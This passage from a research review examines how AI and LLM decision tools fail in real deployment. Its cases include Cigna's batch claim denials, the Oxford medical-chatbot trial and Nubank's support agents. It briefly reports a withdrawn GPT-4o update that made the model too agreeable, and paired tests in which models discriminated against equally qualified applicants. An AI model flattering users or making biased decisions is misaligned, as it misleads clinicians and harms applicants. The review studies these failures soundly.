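The 1.2-second figure is well documented, though no court has tested it. The share of claims PxDx approved and the number of incorrect refusals are less clear. A list can be accurate for most mismatches, and Muney said its purpose was to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

The lawsuit against Cigna has not settled these questions. The plaintiffs allege in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in plan members' interests) proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to assess the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms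 to deny health claims* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs amend them. A ruling at this stage decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it occurred. By August 2026, when the parties filed a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to extend the schedule, the number of named plaintiffs had fallen from six to two and the court had not yet considered class certification.

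### When review becomes a signature

If ProPublica's account is right, human review at Cigna could not have caught many errors. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals in ten seconds, which is too fast to notice the software's mistakes. The physicians who missed errors in AI-drafted patient messages could at least read each draft.

Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. ProPublica does not report a formal speed target, but a doctor who stopped to open files would have looked slow. At naviHealth, the alleged pressure concerned the length of patients' stays. In both cases, staff had a reason to agree with the software whether or not it was right.

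PxDx made it cheap for Cigna to refuse small claims. Former executives said that Cigna had previously paid many of them because a nurse and a doctor had to review each refusal, which could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Individual reviews costing a few hundred dollars each would have used up the whole saving.

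An LLM could make it cheaper to refuse larger and more complicated claims, because it can read a medical file and write a plausible reason for each decision. It would also make a quick signature look more careful, because a page of reasoning about the patient suggests that someone has considered the case, unlike a batch of refusals based on mismatched codes, which is obviously automatic.

### What appeals can and can't show

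News reports and social media posts often give nH Predict a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the lawsuit, where it is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The lawsuit also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That low appeal rate may not be specific to nH Predict, since PBS News Hour reported the same rate for 49 million refusals by US health insurers in 2021.

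The share of all refusals that were wrong depends on two groups:

share wrong = a · p + (1 − a) · q

Here a is the share of refusals that patients appeal, p is the share of appealed refusals that were wrong, and q is the share of the others that were wrong. Appeals reveal a and give an estimate of p, but they contain no information about q. If every reversal marks an error and every other appealed refusal was right, the possible range is enormous:

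| Figures used | Appealed (a) | Reversed on appeal (p) | Share wrong if q = 0 | Share wrong if q = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit's figures for nH Predict | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior approvals, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The second row uses figures from Potter, who reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023. Even the lower limit in that row is serious, because it means about 300,000 reversals in one year. The lawsuit's figures are compatible with almost any error rate.

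The true value of q is probably lower than p, because people are more likely to appeal when their doctor thinks the refusal is plainly wrong. But many people with good cases also give up. Some may be too ill to appeal, and others may decide that a bill of a few hundred dollars isn't worth the trouble. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. To estimate q, independent physicians would have to review a random sample of unappealed refusals.

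Appeal results are also an imperfect measure of p. If a reviewer reverses a refusal because the patient's doctor has sent new records, the first decision may still have been reasonable on the evidence available. Reviewers also uphold some wrong refusals. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test, but if he had stopped after the first appeal, the refusal would have counted as correct in Cigna's records.

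None of these numbers measures how often the software itself is wrong, because nH Predict also produces estimates for patients whose coverage continues, and patients don't appeal estimates that are too generous.

Appeals are also bad at exposing unequal treatment, because a customer sees only one claim. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Black homeowners allege that State Farm's algorithms caused racial disparities in how it processed claims. One plaintiff had a white neighbour with similar roof damage, but most customers have no such comparison.

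### What the regulators' surveys counted

US states regulate most insurance, and their regulators work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Between 2021 and 2025 the NAIC surveyed large insurers in four lines of business. Cole and colleagues give these results:

| Type of insurance | Survey year | Insurers responding | Use, plan or explore AI | Use, plan or explore AI for claims |
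|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2021 | 193 | 88% | 80% |
| Home | 2023 | 194 | 70% | 60% |
| Life | 2023 | 161 | 58% | Not given |
| Health | 2025 | 93 | 84% | 54% |

Other accounts, including Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*, give the figure for health insurers as 92%. If both figures are based on the same 93 companies, they differ by about eight insurers.

Neither figure measures how many insurers use LLMs. The percentages include plans and prototypes as well as systems in use. The health and life surveys also counted generalised linear models, statistical formulas that insurers used long before the current interest in AI, so an insurer with one of these and no LLM would count as an AI user. The car survey also predates ChatGPT.

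The health survey did ask about prior approval. Cole and colleagues report that between 58 and 66 of the 93 insurers (62% to 71%) were using, planning or exploring AI for prior approval and for each of several other areas. Again, the figures could include simple formulas that approve routine requests.

The surveys covered governance and how customers could correct wrong information, but none of the main questions that Cole and colleagues list is about how often the systems were wrong. Nearly a third of health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias, according to the law firm Fenwick.

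The NAIC is now testing a more direct method, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. State examiners can use its questionnaires and checklists to ask an insurer which AI systems it runs, what risks they pose and how it controls them. Twelve states were piloting the tool as of March 2026, and the NAIC expected to adopt it at its autumn meeting, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. Each state can choose whether to use it.

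The tool could give regulators their first consistent picture of where insurers use LLMs. It is less likely to show how often those LLMs make errors. Unless the examiner asks for the results of checking a sample of AI summaries against the original files, an insurer could describe its committees and approval steps in full without ever having done such a check.

### What insurers report about newer claims tools

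Swiss Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has published more figures than most companies. Its corporate insurance business receives over 40,000 claims a year, and since mid-2024 a system called ClaimsGenAI has sorted and scanned the documents as soon as customers report a loss. PYMNTS reports that the system produced more than 1,000 alerts about possible irregularities in its first year. It also identified hundreds of cases, not found by claims handlers, in which Swiss Re might recover money from a third party.

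The recovery cases are the more persuasive result, because the system found opportunities to recover money that experienced staff had missed. But the article gives no figures for how much Swiss Re recovered, how many of the 1,000 alerts were correct, or how many irregular claims produced no alert. If most alerts were false, honest customers may have waited longer for their payouts.

Allianz Partners, which sells travel insurance and assistance services, reports that an AI tool has cut the time to process a claim from days to minutes, with people still overseeing the work. A fast, correct payment helps a stranded traveller, but processing time alone can't distinguish it from a fast, wrong refusal. "Oversight" could mean that an employee reads every file or that someone approves decisions in batches.

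PYMNTS doesn't name a model for either system, so it's unclear how much of the work an LLM does. Neither account gives an error rate for claim summaries or coverage decisions.

In 2025, Medicare also announced its own trial of AI in prior approval, called WISeR, to start in six states in January 2026. The trial is for the traditional government programme, which requires prior approval for few services. That programme handled fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million at the private Medicare Advantage plans. Under WISeR, private companies would use AI to help review requests for selected procedures and would receive a share of the money saved. A clinician would have to confirm each refusal.

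That payment rule creates the same problem as the scorecards at Cigna, because the company that employs the clinician earns more when the clinician agrees with a refusal. The trial's savings can't show whether the AI was right, since a wrong refusal saves as much as a correct one. Appeals would catch some wrong refusals, but how many patients appeal depends partly on the refusal letters, most of which are vague, according to PBS News Hour. Clearer letters written by an LLM may make it easier for patients to spot a mistake and appeal, but if the letters are more convincing, fewer patients may try, and the insurer's record would look better even though its decisions hadn't improved.

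## Which failures appear only when people depend on the system?

No test of Cigna's software could have shown that its doctors would sign refusals in about a second each. An invented refund policy is different, because a developer can find one by asking the model enough questions. One way to sort failures is therefore to ask when each one first shows:

- when someone tests the model alone
- when a person uses it in a study
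- only when an organisation depends on it over time

Failures that appear later are usually harder to find. Anyone can test a model on its own in an afternoon, but a firm may not discover the failures that appear only when people depend on the system until it has let go of the staff who could have handled them.

A model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people perform with its help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on vignettes with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Although GPT-4 is several generations old, the gap between 76% and 92% arose mainly because the physicians either didn't get the right answers out of it or didn't accept them.

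In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe a system's behaviour in use with the formula B = f(M, S, C). Behaviour (B) depends on the model (M), what the firm builds around it, such as instructions, documents and screens (S), and the context, such as who uses it and who oversees them (C). In their hypothetical example, two clinics use the same model to answer a patient's question about drug interactions, but one shows the model's first answer while the other makes the model ask about allergies and current medicines first. The clinics give different advice, and testing the model alone cannot reveal that difference.

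### Six failures sorted

| Failure | When it first shows | Case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Model tested alone | Cursor's invented login policy | Live |
| Missing information from the user | Person uses it | Incomplete patient notes in Kano | Simulated |
| Missed errors | Person uses it | Wrong drafts that 20 US physicians reviewed | Simulated; live rate unknown |
| Ignored good advice | Person uses it | Red alerts in Kenyan clinics | Live |
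| Review reduced to a formality | Organisation depends on it | Cigna's batch refusals | Live for older software; absent for LLMs |
| Lost staff capacity | Organisation depends on it | Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts | Live, but software unknown and lost capacity unmeasured |

The evidence is weakest for the two failures that can occur only within an organisation. It is much easier for researchers to recruit 20 physicians for a simulation than to follow an insurer for two years, so we can infer little from the weak evidence about how common these failures are.

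A better test can also move a failure up the table. Testing how a model handles missing information used to require a real user, but researchers can now program a simulated patient to leave out a symptom unless the model asks about it.

### Workload and time pressure

The largest live experiment on how staff use LLM suggestions took place at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,940 customer service agents with less than a year in the job. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba gave a randomly chosen 2,895 of them an assistant built on its Qwen models, which have since gone through several generations. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

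Agents used the suggestions in 21.5% of chats, and less often when they were handling more chats at once. Alibaba randomised access to the assistant but not workload, so the link between workload and use is only a correlation. Still, it runs against the common worry that busy people accept whatever the system suggests. A busy agent may find it quicker to type a familiar reply than to read a suggestion. Ni and colleagues did not record which suggestions were wrong, so they can't rule out that busy agents checked suggestions less carefully when they did use them.

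Access to the assistant shortened chats by only 1.1%, or about five seconds in an average chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

Among the fifth of agents with the highest ratings before the trial, using the assistant led to lower ratings and more customers returning with the same problem. The tendency of top performers to slip back towards the average can't explain the difference, because those without the assistant would have slipped too. Ni and colleagues found that the top agents using the assistant spent longer away in other chats before returning to each customer, and suspect that the suggestions disrupted a routine that had worked well. If so, the assistant could have made the service worse even if every suggestion was correct.

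Firms may also fill any time they save with more work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Ranganathan and Ye, who observed 200 employees at a US technology company. Using LLMs led employees to take on more tasks and increased their mental load, but did not reduce their overall hours. That would leave no extra time to check the LLM's output. People under this kind of load may miss more LLM errors, but this is still conjecture because neither study counted missed errors.

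### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people ignore warnings because they get so many. It can be a reasonable response. Suppose 20 of 1,000 visits contain a dangerous mistake, and a system flags 18 of them but also flags 10% of the other 980 visits (all figures are invented):

- correct alerts: 18
- false alerts: 0.10 × 980 = 98
- share of alerts that are correct: 18 ÷ (18 + 98) = 16%

A clinician who dismissed every alert would be right 84% of the time but would miss all 18 dangerous mistakes the system caught.

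False alarms are a poor explanation for the ignored alerts in Kenya, since physicians judged about 92% of the reviewed red-alert outputs in Agweyu and colleagues' trial safe and appropriate. Officers could still have tired of correct alerts about minor matters. To test this, researchers would have to randomly vary the number of alerts and see whether staff responded less to the same warning when they received more alerts overall. None of the LLM studies described here did this, so alert fatigue from LLM warnings remains a conjecture.

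Research on image-recognition AI hints at this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report that some doctors found the software's sound signal disturbing, and that false markings on the screen could be exhausting. The study did not measure whether these doctors began to ignore correct markings.

### Reliance over time

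At Alibaba, agents sent suggestions unedited in a steadily rising share of chats over the four weeks, while the share in which they edited one stayed about the same. Agents may have learned that the suggestions were usually good, or they may have stopped reading them closely. Repeat contacts within three days did not rise overall, which favours the first explanation, but a customer who believed a wrong answer would have had no reason to return that soon.

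The study of 5,172 technical support agents described earlier followed them for longer. At first, agents with more than a year in the job accepted 30% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 37% for those with less than three months. After about five months, the two groups accepted suggestions at similar rates. The most skilled agents also accepted more over time, even though the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their work on some measures. The researchers raised over-reliance as a possible reason.

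Reliance can also shrink, as it did when some Kenyan officers lost trust in the first version of AI Consult.

Self-reports also point to growing use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people three times, and the share who said they used AI for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. In the last survey, 59.1% felt confident that they could verify AI's answers to complex problems. These percentages would fit groups of only 21 to 23 people, and feeling confident doesn't show that they could verify the answers.

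Use of LLMs therefore often grows over weeks or months, and the customer service evidence comes from live use. None of these studies tracked m, the share of wrong outputs that staff accept, so they don't show whether over-reliance also grew.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a professional's skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the video as the doctor works, but it is not an LLM.

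*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compared the work of 19 experienced doctors with patients at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did on days when the tool was off, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

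Differences in the patients' age and sex do not fully explain the lower detection rate in the later period, though *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists patient differences among several objections. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

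A better objection is that doctors may have found fewer adenomas because a heavier workload left them tired or hurried, whether or not they had used AI. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The true rise was probably larger, because the second figure omits the first 100 at each centre after the AI arrived. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which would have helped to test this explanation. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

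Pedersen and colleagues ran a prospective trial in live work at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
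| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the original odds, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a modest loss but excludes one as large as the Polish study's central estimate.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the tool, since it didn't help them find more polyps. The inexperienced doctors took well over a year to go from the first phase to the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues think learning could also have hidden a loss in a three-year study by Okumura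 and colleagues, whose doctors kept up their detection rates without AI. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called that result "a reassuring signal".

The strongest evidence for LLMs comes from randomised trials with 1,222 people, reported in *AI assistance reduces persistence and hurts independent performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). According to Shaping Tomorrow's *Competence Debt* (2026), people did better with AI, but after it was taken away they did worse and gave up sooner than people who had never had it. The effects appeared after 10 to 15 minutes and were concentrated among people who had asked for direct answers. That is too short a time to lose a professional skill, so the trials probably measured reduced effort or missed practice. Repeated every day for a year, this could lead to a real loss of skill, but the trials can't show whether it does.

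How people use an LLM seems to matter. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that made users think about how they were using an LLM, and they let it answer for them less often. According to the paper, earlier assistants that withheld answers prevented losses in skill but did not leave users better than people who had no AI.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten frequent LLM users to work without LLMs for four days and keep a diary. The break exposed gaps in how they carried out tasks. With ten people and no measure of their earlier skills, the study can't distinguish lost ability from the inconvenience of losing a familiar tool.

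Evidence from live technical support suggests the opposite. When the assistant in that study crashed, agents who had used it for about three months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the gain was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions most closely. Outages were rare and not random, and speed doesn't prove that the answers were right, but these agents apparently learned something from the suggestions. Many were new to the job, whereas the Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so an assistant might teach beginners but make experts careless. It is still a conjecture that months of LLM use make professionals worse at their work without it.

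### Vendors, firms and reviewers

Suppose a clinic buys a triage tool built on another company's LLM. The vendor knows when the model changed, the clinic knows what happened to its patients, and the nurse who approves a rating knows the case. None of them knows all three, and each may expect another to catch a mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly argues that responsibility for a system's output is spread over its developer, the organisation that deploys it and the user, whereas a clinician's own judgment is the responsibility of one licensed person.

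This can make a failure hard to trace. After an infant died in the Kenyan rollout, nobody could establish whether the officer had ignored the red alerts or the software had failed to show them, and those two problems need different remedies.

Firms can find such gaps before live use. petermccannstrain, in *Helpful, Harmless, and Wrong*, suggests asking who can see a serious failure, halt it, answer for it and undo it. A clinic can list who would do each of these before launch, and any task with no name beside it is a gap.

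Ni and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people make less effort when they share responsibility with technology. Reviewers who share responsibility with an LLM may therefore be less careful. This too is a conjecture, because none of the LLM studies described here varied who was responsible and then counted missed errors.

### Updates after approval

A vendor may change a model after a firm has tested and approved it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too agreeable. In decision support, an agreeable model might endorse a wrong treatment that a clinician had already written down. The incident does not show how many decisions the update affected.

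A firm that switches models could also lose a safeguard, even if it keeps the same instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested three leading models with four set-ups, producing 180 transcripts, an average of 15 per combination. In one set-up, they instructed the model to help users check its answers, for example by stating its assumptions. This raised one model's score for such help to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The test was offline and compared different models, and two versions of the same model may be more alike.

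Little evidence of harm comes from live systems. DPD blamed a system update when its chatbot swore at a customer, but that is the company's own explanation. If the vendor tells a firm about an update, the firm can repeat its original tests and detect many such changes in behaviour. Otherwise, customers may notice them first.

### Isolating the condition that triggers a failure

*How LLM Decision Agents Break*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), offers a way to reproduce deployment failures offline. It counts a failure only when the model breaks a rule that applies to the decision, which keeps out answers that are merely odd or disappointing. The method then works roughly as follows:

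1. Choose a rule, such as that a lender must not treat applicants differently because of their ethnic origin.
2. Find the smallest realistic set-up in which the model breaks the rule every time.
3. Read the model's written reasoning to see what kind of failure it is.
4. Apply a possible fix, then test it in other set-ups as well as the one that prompted it.

The paper applies this to decisions in three regulated settings. A companion paper, *Operational Alignment*, explains how to isolate the trigger. Researchers write two versions of a case that differ in one realistic condition but match in everything relevant to the rule. If the model follows the rule in one version and breaks it in the other, that condition caused the failure.

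The companion paper reports 209,072 such paired decisions by eight leading models. Changing a single condition could raise the same model's violation rate from almost zero to almost 100%. Models systematically turned down equally qualified applicants when a case included a detail that hinted at their demographic group, even though the case never stated the prohibited characteristic.

Standard fixes worked in some set-ups and backfired in others. In one set-up, reminding the model of a regulation raised its rate of violating that regulation by 62 percentage points. A compliance team that had tested the reminder only where it worked would have had good reason to use it everywhere, including where it increased violations.

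A likely reason is that a reminder is more text for the model to weigh against the rest of its instructions. It may help when the model has overlooked the rule, but not when the model is following a conflicting instruction. It might even draw the model's attention to the detail it was supposed to ignore.

Controls outside the model may carry over better, because they can block a message however the model interprets its instructions. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) simulated an LLM agent that contacts people on a business's behalf. Without controls, the agent contacted as many as 220 people in one run. With software limits on its actions and a log of what it did, it made no unlawful contact in any run and usually reached the 14 people it was allowed to contact. The controls also did no harm in a second set-up, where the agent had already complied without them. This test was much smaller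 than the ICML work.

### Would better offline tests have shown these failures?

The ICML results count against the claim that some failures appear only in live use. A bank might first notice biased refusals after launch, but the paired cases reveal the same kind of failure without real applicants. The best agents' decline at Alibaba might also have appeared in a simulation that gave them several chats at once. Such failures may have been seen only in live use because nobody had run the right test.

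But someone has to think of the right test, and testing experts with several chats at once is easier to think of after reading Alibaba's results. Before the trial, a firm might reasonably have tested whether the suggestions were accurate, which would not have revealed the problem. Live use can therefore suggest which condition to study next, even when an offline test could have reproduced the failure.

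The objection is weaker for failures that depend on time and on managers' decisions. A simulation can give a doctor wrong advice today, but it can't easily show what the doctor will do after a year of good advice, or whether an insurer will start ranking reviewers by speed or a bank will cut its call centre staff. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* left one of the five parts of its framework untested for a similar reason. That part concerned how an organisation keeps track of all its agents, and the simulation had only one. Researchers could add months of work, real pay and managers with budgets to a simulation, but once it involves real patients or customers, it is a live pilot.

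Even then, an offline test can often predict what kind of failure to expect. For example, we can suspect without a live trial that doctors who sign refusals in batches will miss mistakes. It is harder to predict how often they will miss them, because the firm keeps changing the conditions. A new speed target could double the share of errors that reviewers accept, and so the number that get through, without any change in the model or its test score.

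The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that the size of some failures depends on conditions that exist only in live use. It is much less clear that any kind of failure is impossible to find in offline tests. The best candidates for such a failure are review that becomes a formality and the loss of staff who could take over from the system, but neither has yet been measured for LLMs.

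## How well did tests before launch predict what happened?

A test before launch can be used to predict how often a system will succeed, which of several systems will do best, and what kinds of mistakes to expect. It may be right about one of these and wrong about another. Suppose a shop tests three chatbots offline and then tries each with real customers (all figures are invented):

| Chatbot | Correct in offline test | Correct in live use |
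|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 72% |
| B | 90% | 66% |
| C | 84% | 60% |

The test ranks the chatbots correctly, so the shop buys the best one. But it overstates the accuracy of all three by 24 percentage points. If customers ask 10,000 questions a month, the shop would expect chatbot A to get 400 wrong based on the test, but in live use it gets 2,800 wrong. The kind of failure may also surprise the shop, because most of the extra errors might come from customers who forget to give their order number, which every test question included.

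The correlation between the two columns is 1, because a constant difference doesn't affect correlation. A test that correlates well with live results is therefore good for choosing between systems, but it may still give a wrong estimate of how many staff the shop can spare.

Most of the studies described so far tested a system only offline or only live, so they can't show how well offline results predict live ones. The best evidence comes from a trial with volunteers and from two companies that compared several versions of their own support agents.

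### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial run from August to October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-level scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each scenario.

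The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine they had fallen ill at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Each person responded to one or two of these scenarios, which gave 600 answers per group.

Given the full vignettes directly, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%.

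People without an LLM chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

A hospital that had relied on the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbots to help many people, but on this measure they made people's answers worse.

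### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions that each model had mentioned:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model had mentioned anything relevant, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the person's final answer.

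Incomplete information explains part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person added more symptoms later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

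The second loss occurred because people left out relevant conditions that the models had mentioned. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. People wrote down an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of these were on the list, which is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The scoring probably exaggerates this second loss, because a shorter list is less likely to include a relevant condition. List length doesn't affect the scores for course of action, since each person chose only one. People using GPT-4o or Command R+ still did worse on that measure than the same model alone, but for Llama 3 the difference could be due to chance.

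### Exam questions and simulated users

Bean and colleagues found that models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people using those models did on vignettes about the same conditions. Developers often cite such scores as evidence that a model is ready for patients. The study used 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it gave the right answer on the matching vignettes.

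The researchers then repeated the trial with simulated users. Across 300 conversations, an LLM played the patient, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. The simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

The simulation therefore revealed part of the problem, since 60.7% is far below 94.9%, but it made the models look much more useful than they were to real people. The simulated users were also too much alike. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and vignette, all ten simulated users made the right choice about where to seek care or all ten made the wrong one.

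Simulated users poorly predicted which vignettes people would find hard. On vignettes where simulated users scored 10 points higher on the course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher, and for two of the three models the true figure could be zero. For naming conditions, simulated users' scores had no relationship to people's scores.

These comparisons were between vignettes, so they show that the tests failed to predict which cases would go wrong, but not whether the tests would identify the best model. Command R+ scored lowest on its own and highest in conversation, which hints that the tests might not, but the margins of error overlap and three models are too few to tell.

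NatWest's fraud agent showed a similar drop. Its improvement over the old phone menu was smaller when the bank's specialists played the customers than when an LLM did.

The Oxford trial was also an offline test, although it involved human participants. The volunteers were not ill, and they were paid £2.25 each. Someone in real pain knows their own symptoms better than a volunteer who has just read about them, but may be too frightened to describe them clearly. The trial can't show which effect is larger.

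The models are also several generations old, and no other study described here repeats the trial with current ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people would do better with them. A model that asks more questions could reduce the first loss. The second may be harder to fix because the person still has to recognise the right answer among the others.

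### What a benchmark takes for granted

Raman and colleagues treat gaps like the one in Oxford as the result of assumptions that the benchmark's designers never wrote down. In their notation, Γ is the part of the gap that one assumption accounts for, so:

gap between benchmark and use = Γ₁ + Γ₂ + Γ₃ + ...

The assumptions fall into two types. Task assumptions concern the conversation itself, such as whether patients give all the relevant facts in one message. Researchers can test these by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, such as whether the patient follows the advice, and researchers can't test these with conversations alone.

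Raman and colleagues then used the Oxford data to estimate each part. They started with the benchmark's conditions and relaxed one assumption at a time:

| What the researchers scored | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full vignette | 95% | |
| Model's answer to one message written by a volunteer | 83% | 12 points |
| Model's suggestions over the whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
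| Volunteer's final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops, which total 31 of the 61 points, come from assumptions about the task, so a better benchmark could reveal them. The last 30 points depend on what people did with the suggestions.

The score fell from 83% to 64% in longer conversations, even though people sometimes added useful facts. This may be because some volunteers asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and the model answered only those. Raman and colleagues also note that relaxing the assumptions in a different order could change the individual figures, and that the split may not hold for other studies.

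Calling the Oxford trial "deployment" is misleading, because the volunteers worked from vignettes. Any further gap between volunteers and real patients would add to the 61 points. The trial's use of volunteers also means that a developer can test some assumptions about outcomes before launch, by recruiting volunteers and recording what they decide.

The other studies that Raman and colleagues cite support their argument to different degrees. Hager and colleagues (2024) tested LLMs on data from real hospital patients and found performance up to 15% lower than on licensing exams. No patient or doctor used the models in that test, so the drop came entirely from the more realistic cases.

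The Nigerian study by Abaluck and colleagues is a better example of a wrong assumption about outcomes. Academic reviewers preferred the LLM-assisted plans, but laboratory tests did not confirm a benefit. A developer who took the reviewers' preference as a sign of better care would have predicted one. In the Kenyan trial too, better recorded decisions did not clearly lead to better outcomes for patients.

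Raman and colleagues also cite Tiller and colleagues (2026) as evidence of the gap, but that paper's title describes an audit of chatbots' accuracy, references and readability. Such an audit can find wrong answers, but that alone doesn't show whether a benchmark predicted them.

A test can also make a system look worse than it is. For example, the repeat of the ChatGPT Health triage test counted some apparently safe advice as missed emergencies.

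### Nubank's card delivery agent

Companies can avoid many assumptions about the task by building tests from their own customers' conversations. Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users, did this for several LLM support agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), written by the bank's staff, reports that the offline tests predicted customers' ratings well.

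Their main example is an agent for customers whose new bank card hasn't arrived. It looks up the delivery, asks about the address and can order a replacement. The team tested it in four steps:

1. Three analysts labelled real conversations for five kinds of failure, such as not checking the delivery data or giving a long-winded reply. Each kind had between 90 and 888 examples.
2. The team wrote instructions for LLM judges and adjusted them until they agreed better with the analysts.
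3. The judges scored each new version of the agent, and the team dropped the versions that looked weak.
4. The remaining versions went to 1% of live traffic at first and then to more.

Right after each contact, Nubank measured customers' opinions with a net promoter score, which is the share of people who would warmly recommend the service minus the share who are unhappy with it.

Gupta and colleagues compared the original agent, V0, with ten later versions. V8 and V10 cut the average offline failure rate by about 20 to 25 points and raised customers' ratings the most, by 37 points. V6 barely improved offline, and its ratings barely changed. The share of customers helped without a member of staff also rose as offline results improved, by up to 29 points.

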